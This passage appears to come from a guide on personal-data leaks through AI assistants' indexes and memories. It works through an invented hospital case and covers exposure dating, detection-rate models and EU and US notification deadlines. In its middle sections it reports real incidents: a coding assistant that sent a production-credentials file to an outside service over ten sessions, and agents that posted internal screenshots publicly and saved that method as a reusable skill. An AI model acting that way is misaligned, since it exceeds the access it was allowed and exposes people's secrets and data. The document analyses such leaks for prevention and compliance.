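| Level | Very high | High |
| Flag | More than 100 people | None |

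The exposure scores higher than the confirmed leak, although nobody may have read the 240 files and at least one person certainly read about the nurse. This is because the formula measures potential impact, and the files contain more damaging information than the summary. If M-553 had included the diagnosis, it would have scored 4.25, so with the same data a known reader adds only 0.25. Even an unknown number of readers would add only 0.5.

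The folder's higher score describes what could happen to an employee if someone had read the file, with almost no allowance for how likely that is, so it isn't stronger evidence of harm. An organisation should therefore report the severity level together with the strength of evidence, classifying the folder as very high and exposed, and the summary as high and confirmed. The exposure needs urgent investigation because the harm depends so much on whether anyone read the files. For the summary, the organisation needs to act on behalf of a particular nurse whose colleagues already know something they shouldn't.

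Both scores involve judgement. ENISA gives 0 for a laptop lost in transit but 0.25 when some customers "could access" other customers' accounts. The second case is closer to a folder that all staff could search. Scored that way, the folder would get 4.25 and stay at the same level.

The summary's score depends more on the assessor's choices. ENISA gives a DPC of 3 to the fact that someone was tested for a particular disease, without the result, and 2 to the fact that someone had blood tests in an emergency room. A medical restriction on night work falls between these examples. With a DPC of 2, M-553 would score 2.25, which is only medium. The choice is harder because the summary was deleted, and it might have named the condition even though neither surviving answer did.

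## Working out how long an exposure lasted

ENISA's severity formula has no term for time, so the invented hospital's personnel folder would score 4 whether it had been open to all staff for an hour or a year. An investigator still needs to know the duration, because it determines which logs to search, how many people could have come across the information, and how much evidence has already expired. News reports often give a single duration without specifying which events mark its start and end.

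### Six dates that reports confuse

| Date | Event that fixes it | Invented hospital case (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure begins | A change lets the wrong people reach the information | 2 March |
| First leak | Someone not entitled to the information receives it | Between 16 March and 11 May |
| Source repaired | Someone or something corrects the label, permission or code | 20 April |
| Detection | Someone responsible recognises the exposure | 29 May |
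| Last derived copy removed | The last known summary, memory or cached answer goes out of reach | 29 May, provisionally |
| People told | The people whose data it is receive a notice | Not yet on 29 May |

These events can happen in almost any order. A routine sync repaired the hospital's folder 39 days before anyone knew that it needed repair.

The first leak can be dated only to a range because the ward manager's answer of 16 March no longer exists. The oldest surviving answer that contains the nurse's restriction is from 11 May, so the first leak happened no later than that and, if the retrieval log is complete, no earlier than 16 March.

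The date of detection can be ambiguous too. If U-1764 thought the 14 April answer was odd but told nobody, that doesn't count as detection, because U-1764 isn't responsible for the assistant. The group recognised the leaked summary on 29 May, but it could recognise the folder's permission fault only after following the summary's source links. If that took until 2 June, the time to detection for the folder was 92 days, although the folder had been open for only 49.

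### The hospital's 49, 74 and 88 days

Staff could reach the personnel folder through retrieval for 49 days, from 2 March to 20 April. The Ward 7 team could reach the summary through memory for 74 days, from 16 March to 29 May. The two periods overlap by 35 days, which count only once, so the whole exposure lasted 49 + 74 − 35 = 88 days.

Only the part of P-1147 that the assistant had summarised was accessible for all 88 days, to all staff until 20 April and to one ward after that. The other files in the folder were accessible for 49 days. A report that gives only the 88-day total would overstate the exposure for most of the employees whose files are in the folder.

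These figures count the days between two dates. Counting both the first and last day would give 89, so a report should say which method it uses. For an exposure shorter than a day or two, the report should give hours and a time zone.

The 88-day figure is also provisional, because nobody has yet searched the personal memories of the people who received answers. If the group found a copy there and removed it on 10 June, the exposure window would grow to 100 days. Since information can survive a deletion, the group should also check that the removal worked before treating that date as final.

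By 29 May, the full-text log went back only to 29 April, nine days after the repair, so it no longer held the text of any question or answer from the 49 days of retrieval. The investigator could still work out who had retrieved which chunks and when, because the metadata from 2 March would be kept until 29 August.

### Setting bounds when the logs have expired

Without a complete log, an investigator can often still put limits on the duration. This takes four dates: the last one on which the control demonstrably worked (*a*), the first on which it had demonstrably failed (*b*), the last on which it was still failing (*c*), and the first on which it worked again (*d*). Then:

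c − b ≤ duration ≤ d − a

Suppose the hospital group had lost its sync and retrieval logs. The record of M-553 would still show that the assistant had the file's contents on 16 March, in a memory open to the ward. If a backup of the index from 28 February had the correct label, the exposure would have begun between 28 February and 16 March. If the backup were missing too, the investigator could use the day the software first indexed the folder, say 12 January, as the earliest possible start. The table applies the formula to the whole exposure, which ended on 29 May.

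| Evidence that survives (invented) | Exposure began | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Sync log | 2 March | 88 days |
| Index backup and the record of M-553 | 28 February to 16 March | 74 to 90 days |
| Record of M-553 and the date of first indexing | 12 January to 16 March | 74 to 137 days |
| The complaint and the date of first indexing | 12 January to 29 May | 0 to 137 days |

Release notes, change requests, file timestamps and emails that quote an answer can narrow such a range. A refused request also helps, but only if the control that later failed was the one that refused it. The lower bound holds only if the fault was continuous between *b* and *c*. If a sync broke the label every Monday and another sync fixed it every Tuesday, the true exposure could be much shorter.

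An exposure may have begun before the oldest surviving log entry. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of the intrusions that Google's security company Mandiant investigated in 2025, describes malware that stayed in networks for nearly 400 days. A victim that kept logs for the usual 90 days would have no record of how the attackers got in. If it dated the intrusion from its oldest suspicious entry, it would underestimate the length by about 300 days.

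### How long until somebody notices

The hospital found its leak because a reader complained. A simple model gives an idea of how long that usually takes. Suppose that an exposed record appears in λ answers a day, and that each appearance has a probability *p* of being the one that a reader recognises and reports. If the appearances come at random at a steady average rate, and each reader's reaction is independent of the others', then:

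mean time to detection = 1 / (λp)

P(still undetected after t days) = exp(−λpt)

With λ = 0.5, or one answer every two days, and *p* = 0.02, the mean time to detection is 1/(0.5 × 0.02) = 100 days. The chance that the exposure is still undetected after 88 days is exp(−0.88), or about 41%. As a check, the record appears in about 44 answers over 88 days, and the chance that all 44 readers miss it is 0.98⁴⁴, also about 41%.

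The time depends heavily on how often people retrieve the record. These figures keep *p* at 0.02:

| Answers a day (λ) | Mean time to detection | Chance of no detection after 88 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 days | Under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 100 days | 41% |
| 0.05 | 1,000 days | 92% |

Records that people rarely retrieve therefore stay exposed longest, but popular records appear just as many times, on average, before someone reports them. The first report takes an average of 1/*p* appearances, or 50, and λ affects only how quickly those appearances happen. To reduce the number of people who see a record, the operator has to make each reader more likely to report it, or find the exposure without waiting for readers.

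### Adding an audit and a honeytoken

Suppose that the operator also audits its permissions every 30 days, that each audit has a 50% chance of finding the fault, and that the exposure begins just after an audit. Suppose too that a honeytoken in the same folder raises an alarm once every 50 days on average while the folder is open. The honeytoken adds 0.02 to the daily detection rate *h*, which readers alone put at λp = 0.01. With *T* days between audits and a chance *A* that each one succeeds, the mean time to detection is:

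(1 − e^(−hT)) / (h × [1 − (1 − A)e^(−hT)])

Two audits take place before day 88, so the chance of no detection by then is exp(−88h) × 0.5².

| Means of detection | Mean time to detection | Chance of no detection after 88 days |
|---|---|---|
| Readers only | 100 days | 41% |
| Readers and audit | 41 days | 10% |
| Readers and honeytoken | 33 days | 7% |
| All three | 25 days | 2% |

The audit and the honeytoken each help a lot, but the rates given for them are guesses, and operators should replace them with their own. The comparison of index labels with source permissions would do better than either, because it runs every night and doesn't depend on anyone retrieving the file.

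### Why memory adds delay

Ward 7's assistants read M-553 three times in 74 days, or about 0.04 times a day. If *p* were 0.02, the expected wait for a report would be more than three years, and the chance of any complaint within three readings would be about 6%. One complaint isn't enough to tell whether the hospital was lucky or, more probably, *p* is much higher on a small ward where everyone knows the nurse.

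For other memories, *p* may be lower than for documents, because the reader sees a paraphrase with no file name and may think the model made it up. The system may also write a memory weeks before it first reads it, and no reader can report it until then.

Repairing the source can delay detection further. Take the record with λ = 0.5 again, but suppose that a sync closes the folder after 49 days and leaves only a summary that people read as rarely as M-553. When rates change, the exponents for the separate periods add up:

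exp(−[0.5 × 0.02 × 49 + 0.04 × 0.02 × 39]) ≈ 59%

The repair raises the chance that nobody has noticed the exposure by day 88 from 41% to 59%, because it removes most of the opportunities to notice it. A honeytoken in the folder would also stop helping on the day of the repair, so with one in place the chance rises from 7% to 22%.

### Where the model breaks down

If the same four people see the record in all 44 appearances, and none of them recognises it as restricted the first time, seeing it again may not make a report more likely. With four independent chances rather than 44, the probability of no report is 0.98⁴, or 92%.

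Repeated audits can also miss the same leaks each time. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* describes passwords that the coding agent Claude Code had saved inside approved commands, in settings files that then became public. Common scanning tools often missed these passwords because the tools look for typical key formats, and a password typed into a command can look like any other word. A scanner that missed a password for this reason would still miss it if run every month. If the hospital's second audit could find only what the first had found, the 10% in the table above would be 21%.

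Rates also change over time. Personnel files come up more often when managers plan shifts, and staff report more after a well-publicised leak. An agent can also raise the rate through its own actions. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) describes agents that posted screenshots publicly because they needed to show them to reviewers and had no way to attach them. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a reusable skill and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings within a week.

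That case also shows why a high λ doesn't guarantee early detection. Across the affected organisations, 93% of the images were in repositories that employees had created under their own usernames, where a company's security team would have little reason to look. The Glow Labs researchers began notifying organisations on 9 September 2026, but the article doesn't include the date the first images appeared.

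The model also leaves out the time between a report and a response, which can last for weeks.

### Dates in real cases

In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential, although customers had set a policy that should have prevented this. The fault affected each user's Sent Items and Drafts folders. According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers first reported it on 21 January, Microsoft issued an advisory on 3 February, and Microsoft was still deploying a fix to its servers on 10 February. It expected to finish by 24 February.

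Nobody outside Microsoft seems to know when the fault began. Windows Central says that Copilot had been able to summarise the emails since late January, apparently treating the first complaint as the start. CPO Magazine (2026) calls the start unclear and notes that Copilot Chat's features had been reaching business customers since September 2025. If the fault began at the start of that September and Microsoft finished the fix on schedule, it lasted up to 176 days. It lasted at least 20 days for a customer still waiting for the fix on 10 February.

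Microsoft told ITPro that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). The NHS in England, which had posted a notice about the fault, similarly said that the emails stayed accessible only to their authors and that no patient data was exposed (Shrivastava, 2026, *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users*). On this evidence, the emails didn't leak to another person, but Copilot did receive them, which the customers' policy was meant to prevent.

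A password leak through a coding assistant is hard to date for a different reason. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* describes how an engineer asked the assistant to review software changes. The project's instructions directed it to a file for one access token, but the file also held production passwords and other credentials. In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service. Each session was a leak unless the company had allowed that service to receive its passwords.

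Ten sessions in 21 days is close to the model's rate of one appearance every two days. With *p* at 0.02, the chance that nobody would notice any of the ten is 82%, so three weeks without detection isn't surprising. The assistant eventually wrote that it had leaked secrets and advised replacing them, but detection requires a responsible person to read such a message. The exposure ends only when the company changes the passwords, because anyone with a copy can use them until then. The article gives no calendar dates and doesn't say when the company made the change. UA.News reports that outsiders used some of the planted keys in Moore's tests within hours, while Dragos reports that visits to some of the planted links came months later.

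The start date of the exposure is also unknown for 302.ai, a service that offers many AI models through one account. Its publicly readable storage held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs and over 26,000 archives with material such as conversation summaries. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* reports that its researchers found the files on 2 August 2026, told the company on 11 August, and saw the storage closed on 8 September. TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* calls the response prompt, although Cybernews saw the storage closed 28 days after reporting it. It also lists as unanswered how long the files had been open and whether anyone else found them. The timestamps in the chat logs could help a little, because the oldest would show how far back the exposed material went, but the storage might have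 become public much later.

An exposure may have lasted a long time even if it was fixed quickly once reported. The company behind the app Chat & Ask AI fixed a Firebase misconfiguration within hours of a report on 20 January 2026, but Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* (2026) warns that the database may have been vulnerable for a long time before that.

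The dates are better documented for Asana, which makes work-management software. A fault in its server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI assistants to other software, could have let users see other organisations' data. UpGuard reports that Asana released the server on 1 May 2025 and that the fault appears to have been there from the start. According to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025), Asana identified the fault on 4 June and estimated that it affected about 1,000 customers. SANS (2025) says that Asana kept the server switched off from 5 to 17 June. The exposure therefore probably lasted 35 days.

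Mashable (2025) writes that Asana took the server offline and informed customers on 16 June. Reading that as one date for both events gives an exposure of 46 days. Asana also asked customers to check their logs and their AI tools' output for data that wasn't theirs. A summary saved by one of those tools could remain for months after the repair, as M-553 did, and there is no published date for the removal of the last such copy.

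The ChatGPT fault of March 2023 had an unusually precise start. OpenAI reported on 24 March that a server change at 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March had triggered a bug in the software behind its cache. Some users saw the titles of other people's chats, and some subscribers' payment details may have been visible to others during a nine-hour window. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline the same day. It could not rule out that a few emails with payment details had gone to the wrong people before 20 March.

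| Case and store | Exposure began | First leak | Detection | Source repaired | People told | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Chat: retrieval from mailboxes | Unknown, by 21 January 2026 | None to another person known | 21 January by customers; Microsoft's date unknown | Under way on 10 February | Customers on 3 February | Office365ITPros, CPO Magazine |
| Coding assistant: a local file, not an index or memory | Unknown | First of ten sessions, date unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | TechRadar |
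| 302.ai: a related store of chats and files | Unknown | None confirmed beyond the researchers' access | 2 August 2026 by researchers; the company's date unknown | By 8 September | Unknown | Cybernews |
| Asana: live retrieval through a connector, not memory | Probably 1 May 2025 | None confirmed | 4 June | Access cut on 5 June; back on 17 June | 16 June | UpGuard, SANS, Mashable |
| ChatGPT: a cache, a related store | 20 March 2023, possibly earlier for some emails | 20 March, or earlier | 20 March | Offline on 20 March | Public account on 24 March | OpenAI |

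None of these accounts says when the last derived copy was removed. They also don't involve agent memory in the strict sense, so they provide no direct check on how much delay memory adds.

### What Mandiant's and IBM's averages measure

Dwell time is how long an attacker is in a network before someone detects the intrusion. Kutscher reports a global median of 14 days in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers who had got themselves hired.

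IBM reported a much longer time for 2026, a mean of 247 days to identify and contain a breach. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) divides this into 183 days to identify the breach and 64 to contain it. Baker Donelson (2026), a law firm, notes that the mean had risen for the first time after five years of improvement, and that breaches of data stored in several places took 256 days. This would be consistent with extra copies prolonging an exposure, but the difference from the overall mean is only nine days, and such breaches may differ in other ways.

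A median and a mean aren't directly comparable, because a few very long cases raise the mean but hardly move the median. Even in the simple model above, where the mean is 100 days, half of all exposures are discovered within 69 days. The samples also differ, since Mandiant's cases come from its own investigations, while IBM surveyed 602 organisations that had a security incident between March 2025 and February 2026, according to Alston & Bird (2026), another law firm.

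Neither figure is a good benchmark for the hospital's 88 days. Mandiant's dwell time starts when an attacker gets in, and the hospital had no attacker. Mandiant's average is also shortened by criminals who reveal themselves by demanding a ransom, and a wrong access label gives no such signal. An attacker moving through a network may also set off alarms that an employee asking an ordinary question would not. IBM's sample is broader, but its averages don't separate leaks through an assistant's index or memory from stolen laptops or hacked databases.

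Both sets of figures also include only incidents that someone discovered. Suppose that 100 exposures begin on the same day. Half involve frequently retrieved records, with a mean time to detection of 10 days, and half involve rarely retrieved ones, with a mean of 1,000 days. After a year, people will have found all 50 of the first group and about 15 of the second, leaving about 35 still open. The average time to detection for the 65 found is about 48 days, while the true average for all 100 is 505 days.

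## Notifying authorities, customers and the people affected

By the afternoon of 29 May, the fictional hospital group knows that its assistant disclosed a nurse's medical restriction to an employee, but the group hasn't yet told the nurse or any authority. How soon it must do so depends on its legal role, when it counts as aware of the breach, and how much risk the breach creates. The deadlines given here are those in force in December 2026 unless a later date is stated.

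### Who has to act

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places the main duty on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data are used. A processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. The hospital group runs both the assistant and the model server, so it is the controller and does not have to wait for a processor to report a leak. If it rented the assistant, the supplier would normally be its processor, and the company running the model would usually be a further processor working for the supplier. A model provider that also uses prompts for its own purposes, such as training, is a controller for that use.

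National data protection authorities agree on common guidance through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023), a supplier acting as a processor must tell its customer, the controller, without undue delay once it has established that a breach has occurred. It doesn't need to assess the risk first. If one fault affects many customers, the supplier must report to each of them. A contract can let the supplier notify the authority on a customer's behalf, but the customer remains legally responsible.

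The GDPR doesn't set a number of hours for a processor to inform the controller, and the controller in principle counts as aware only once the processor has done so. Each company in the chain can therefore add days before the controller's deadline starts. Asana, for example, identified the fault in its connector on 4 June 2025 and informed customers on 16 June. A customer that hadn't noticed anything itself would have had no reason to start an assessment in those twelve days. Controllers can reduce the delay by writing a fixed limit, such as 24 hours, into the contract. This works only if they know who handles their data. In the Dragos tests, hundreds of routes to AI models included a system the testers couldn't identify.

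### When an odd answer becomes awareness

The EDPB considers a controller aware when it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. The controller may investigate briefly after a first report, and it doesn't count as aware while it does so. In one example from the EDPB's guidelines, a customer tells a bank that he has received someone else's statement. The bank investigates for less than 24 hours, concludes that a breach has occurred, and must then notify the authority.

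A strange answer from an assistant needs this short investigation more than a misdirected statement does, because the model may have invented the answer. If U-3078 had said only that the assistant made an odd remark about a colleague, the group would not yet have been aware of a breach. It becomes aware when someone responsible finds the same information in M-553, the summary in the ward's shared memory. The group can't wait for the full set of tests that would rule out a guess by the model, because awareness requires only reasonable certainty, not proof.

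The group's position would be more difficult if a nightly permission check had flagged the ward manager's retrieval on 16 March and nobody had opened the alert. The group could argue that it became aware only on 29 May. But under the guidelines, controllers must act on any initial alert, and a controller that is slow to investigate a real breach may be treated as having failed to notify. The GDPR also requires measures that detect breaches promptly, so even if the argument succeeded on notification, it could amount to admitting that the group lacked those measures.

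Organisations find it hard to determine when they became aware of a breach. An expert group's contribution to the European Commission's 2020 review of the GDPR, quoted by the data policy think tank CIPL, found that organisations often report cases that are probably below the notification threshold because they fear a fine. The fine for failing to notify can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach carries no penalty, so notifying early carries less financial risk than failing to notify.

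### Deadlines in the EU

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33(1) | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to result in a risk to people | 72 hours after awareness, where feasible | Data protection authority | Nature of the breach, approximate numbers of people and records, contact, likely consequences, measures |
| GDPR, Article 33(2) | A processor becomes aware of any personal data breach | Without undue delay | Controller | Not listed in the law; usually set by contract |
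| GDPR, Article 34 | A breach likely to result in a high risk to people | Without undue delay | The people affected | Nature of the breach in plain language, contact, likely consequences, measures |
| NIS2, Article 23 | A significant incident at an organisation the directive covers | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month after the notification | National incident response team or other competent authority | First whether malice or cross-border effects are suspected, then severity, then cause and remedies |
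| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Market surveillance authority | The incident and its link to the system |
| AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office | Relevant facts and possible corrective measures |

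The GDPR thresholds matter most for an ordinary leak. A controller must notify the authority *unless* the breach is unlikely to result in a risk, so a controller that can't tell whether people are at risk has to notify. The EDPB's *Personal data breaches* (2025), a short guide for organisations, and the law firm Taylor Wessing both paraphrase this as a breach "likely to result in a risk". The paraphrase is easier to read, but it obscures the duty to notify when the risk is uncertain.

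A controller can't delay its notice because facts are missing. The law allows it to send an incomplete notice within 72 hours and add to it later, and a notice sent after 72 hours has to explain the delay. The controller must record every breach, even one it need not report, in an internal register with the facts, effects and remedies. The EDPB recommends that it also record why it decided not to notify.

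The EU may soon relax these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. LexBlog (2025) explains that the proposal would require notice to the authority only for a breach likely to result in a *high* risk, and would extend the deadline to 96 hours. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October 2026 that the member states had agreed their position. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that this position keeps both changes, and that they are not yet law. The 72-hour limit and the lower threshold therefore still apply. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a law firm bulletin of 24 November, says that negotiations can begin once the European Parliament adopts its own position. EU leaders aim to finish by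 the end of 2027.

The part of the Omnibus that concerns AI was adopted on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, but the changes to incident reporting are still proposals. The same article reports that the Council wants each country to have a single entry point for incident reports, whereas the Commission proposed one for the whole EU. The EDPB has separately drafted a common notification form. It consulted on the form until 5 August 2026 and was to decide afterwards when to introduce it. Until the form is introduced, controllers should use their own authority's form.

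NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, covers most medium-sized and large hospitals, along with sectors such as energy and transport. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to other people. If a stranger copied thousands of patient records through the assistant, that would probably qualify, and the group would have to send an early warning within 24 hours as well as the GDPR notice. One nurse's restriction appearing in a ward memory would hardly qualify. Each country implements the directive through its own law, so the group needs to check the national rules.

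The AI Act's duty falls on providers of high-risk systems, such as one that ranks job applicants. An assistant that searches staff documents isn't ordinarily high-risk. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so a grave leak from a high-risk system could arguably qualify. *On a l'impression que la Commission écoute davantage ceux qui enfreignent*, from the French technology site Clubic, reports that the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The 2027 date applies to the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and the 2028 date to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 73 isn't part of the postponed chapter, but it has little to apply to until the rules that define high-risk systems take effect. Article 55 already applies, but only to the makers of the most capable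 models.

### Deadlines in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, so the duties depend on the kind of data and the kind of company.

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA breach rule (45 CFR 164.400–414) | A breach of unsecured health information held by a healthcare provider, insurer or their contractor | Without unreasonable delay, at most 60 days after discovery | The people affected; the federal health department; the media if over 500 residents of a state are affected | What happened, types of data, how people can protect themselves, remedies, contact |
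| Securities rule (Form 8-K, Item 1.05) | A cybersecurity incident that a listed company judges material to investors | Four business days after that judgement | The public, through a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission | Nature, scope, timing and material effect |
| California Civil Code, section 1798.82 | Someone acquires certain unencrypted personal data without authority | 30 days after discovery, with limited exceptions | Residents affected; the attorney general too if over 500 | What happened, types of data, dates if known, contact |
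| New York General Business Law, section 899-aa | Unauthorised access to, or acquisition of, certain private data | 30 days after discovery | Residents affected and several state agencies | Types of data, contact, where to get help |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident at the developer of a frontier model | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority | Date, why the incident qualifies, a plain description |
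| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A safety incident at a large developer of frontier models | 72 hours after determining that one occurred | The state's new oversight office | Date, why the incident qualifies, a plain description |

If a breach affects fewer than 500 people, HIPAA lets the organisation report it to the Department of Health and Human Services once a year, within 60 days after the year ends. The organisation must still notify the people affected within the usual time limit. In California, companies must send a sample of the notice to the attorney general within 15 days of notifying residents.

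HIPAA's notification period can start earlier than the GDPR's. A healthcare provider is treated as having discovered a breach on the first day that anyone in its workforce, other than the person responsible, knows of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. If the hospital were American and M-553 concerned a patient, the 60 days could have begun on 14 April, when U-1764 received an answer, provided that U-1764 recognised it as a leak. The rule wouldn't apply to the actual M-553, because HIPAA excludes employment records that a hospital holds as an employer, even if they mention an illness.

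These laws also treat leaks between colleagues more leniently. HIPAA exempts some good-faith mistakes within an organisation, including accidental disclosures between people authorised to see patient data, as long as nobody misuses the information. California exempts data that an employee acquires in good faith for the company's purposes and doesn't use or disclose improperly. Many leaks through an internal assistant would fall under one of these exemptions. A leak from one customer to another usually wouldn't, though the state laws would still apply only to the kinds of data they list.

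The securities rule would rarely apply to a leak in a single answer, since few such leaks would matter to an investor. It could apply if an assistant exposed a merger plan or a large part of a customer database. The four-day deadline runs from when the company decides the incident is material, but it must decide without unreasonable delay.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act would almost never apply to an ordinary retrieval leak. Both cover companies that train the most powerful models, not organisations that use them. Reportable incidents include injuries that follow the theft of a model's weights, loss of control over a model, and catastrophic harm. A company covered by both laws could have a serious leak from its users' chat memories and not have to report it under either law, but still have to give notice under the GDPR and state breach laws.

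### Does exposure without proof of reading count?

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to outcomes such as unauthorised disclosure of, or access to, personal data. A wrong permission is a security failure, but if nobody used it, it isn't clear that it led to any such outcome. The EDPB gives the example of a web host whose code let any user see any other user's account details. If nobody appears to have exploited the flaw, there may be no notifiable breach, but the host's customers should probably record it and may still have failed in their duty to keep data secure.

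In another of its examples, however, a company that loses an unencrypted USB key has to notify even though it usually can't find out whether a stranger has read the data. Part of the reason is that the company has lost the data as well as exposed it. But the example also shows that a controller can't assume nobody read the data just because it doesn't know whether anyone did.

The hospital's personnel folder is closer to the web host, because the retrieval log covers all 49 days in which staff could search it. If the log shows that nobody outside the personnel department retrieved a particular file, the group has good reason to believe the file stayed private. It should first test that the log records every retrieval, since Microsoft's Copilot log omitted file names for some requests. If the log had expired, the group would be in the same position as the owner of the lost key. It would have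 no evidence about who had seen files that contained diagnoses and were open to all staff, so it should notify.

### Does an answer shown to a colleague count?

Disclosing personal information to a colleague counts as a breach if the colleague wasn't entitled to it. The guidelines' definition covers disclosure to any unauthorised recipient, and they make clear that a breach can come from an organisation's own internal processing. Whether the group must report it depends on the risk. The closest published comparison is a case in the EDPB's short guide, in which an insurance agent opens a spreadsheet and finds that he can see other agents' customers. The case simplifies one of 18 fictitious scenarios published by the board and summarised by JD Supra.

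| | Insurance agent (EDPB's example) | Summary M-553 (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | About two dozen customers | One nurse |
| Data | Nothing sensitive | A medical restriction |
| Recipients | One agent, bound by professional secrecy | Two ward colleagues, possibly two more people |
| First reaction | The agent reports it without undue delay | Nobody reports it until 45 days after the first colleague's answer |
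| Repair | The agent deletes the message and confirms this in writing | The group deletes the summary, but readers may remember it |
| Result | Record it, but notify nobody | Notify the authority |

The group could argue that its staff are trustworthy. The guidelines accept that data sent to the wrong department may pose little risk if the organisation can rely on the recipient not to read it or to take no further action. That argument is much weaker here than for an unopened file, because the recipients know the nurse, may plan shifts with her, and can't forget what they read even if they sign a written assurance. The guidelines also say that organisations should consider damage likely when a breach reveals health data. A careful group would therefore notify the authority, even though one affected person might seem too few.

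### Must derived memories be counted separately?

A notice gives approximate numbers of people and of records. A derived copy can add to the number of records but not to the number of people. The nurse is one person even if her restriction appears in a file, a summary and four answers, so adding up the copies would overstate how many people the breach affected.

The GDPR doesn't explain how to count records, so the notice should state what was counted. "One personnel file and one summary derived from it" is clearer than "two records". The summary also needs its own dates and recipients, because the ward could still read it after the sync closed the folder. Someone has to read each derived memory before counting the people affected, since the assistant may have merged notes about several employees into one entry.

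One notice can cover both the folder and the summary. The EDPB allows a bundled notice for several similar breaches over a short time if the same type of data was breached in the same way. The folder and the summary share a cause but exposed the data by different routes, so the group shouldn't rely on bundling to gain time.

### The hospital's timeline from 29 May

The times in this table are invented, like the rest of the case. In the case, the group operates in one EU country. If it operated in several, it would normally notify the lead authority in the country of its main establishment.

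| Date (2026) | What the group learns or does |
|---|---|
| Friday 29 May, 10:00 | U-3078 reports the answer. The first assessment begins. |
| 29 May, 15:00 | The privacy team matches the answer to M-553. The group is now aware of a breach. |
| Monday 1 June, 11:00 | It sends the authority a first notice and tells the nurse. |
| Tuesday 2 June, 11:00 | It traces the summary to the permission fault and finds that the whole folder had been open to staff. |
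| Thursday 4 June | It finishes searching the retrieval log, adds the folder to its notice, and decides what to tell the other employees. |
| Wednesday 10 June | It finds and removes a copy of the summary in U-2950's personal memory. |
| Thursday 11 June | It sends a further addition with the new end date. |

The 72 hours include the weekend and end on Monday 1 June at about 15:00. Under a general EU rule, a period of two days or more must include at least two working days. This might give the group slightly longer, but the group has no good reason to rely on it. The proposed 96-hour limit would give it until Tuesday afternoon. The proposal's higher threshold would matter more, because the group would then need to notify the authority only if it judged the risk to the nurse to be high.

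The folder could be a newly discovered part of the same breach, or a second breach with a deadline of 5 June. Sending the addition on 4 June is on time in either case.

The first notice can be short. It should state what the group doesn't know, so that the authority doesn't mistake silence for a clean result:

> On 29 May we established that our staff assistant had disclosed one employee's medical restriction to at least two colleagues. The information came from a personnel file summary that the assistant saved on 16 March. We do not yet know how it gained access to the file, whether it used other files, or whether further copies exist. We deleted the summary on 29 May and no longer hold its text. We will report again by 5 June.

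The group would also include its contact details, the likely consequences for the employee and the measures it plans. The notice doesn't need the nurse's name or a description of her condition. No one should draft the notice in the assistant or save it in a folder that the assistant indexes.

### What the notice can say without the text

By 4 June the group knows much more, but it will never recover the text of the answers to the ward manager and U-1764. The metadata still support these lines:

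> Staff could search personnel files on 240 employees through the assistant for 49 days, from 2 March to 20 April. Our records show that the assistant retrieved passages from one file for one person who was not entitled to them. It later used a summary of those passages in answers to three other people. The text of two of the four answers has expired, so we cannot say what the assistant told those two people. The summary remained available to one ward until 29 May, 74 days after the assistant saved it.

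The figures stay separate because the 88-day total applies only to the nurse, and "one employee affected" would leave out the people whose files any member of staff could have retrieved. The group could add that it found no other retrieval by an unauthorised person, but it should say that it checked a log covering the whole period, because without such a log the finding would mean almost nothing.

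On 11 June the group reports that the copy in U-2950's memory extended the exposure to 100 days. The authority can accept such a correction more easily if the earlier notice said the search was still going on.

If the metadata had expired as well, the group would have only the record of M-553 and an old index backup, so it would have to give a range. It could say that the exposure lasted between 74 and 90 days up to 29 May, that it involved up to 240 employees, and that it couldn't establish whose files the assistant had retrieved. The GDPR accepts approximate numbers, and a wide range with the reason for it is better than a precise figure taken from the surviving logs alone.

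The group should also pause deleting the retrieval metadata its notice is based on, because the oldest entries are due to expire on 29 August and the authority may ask questions after that.

### Telling the nurse and her colleagues

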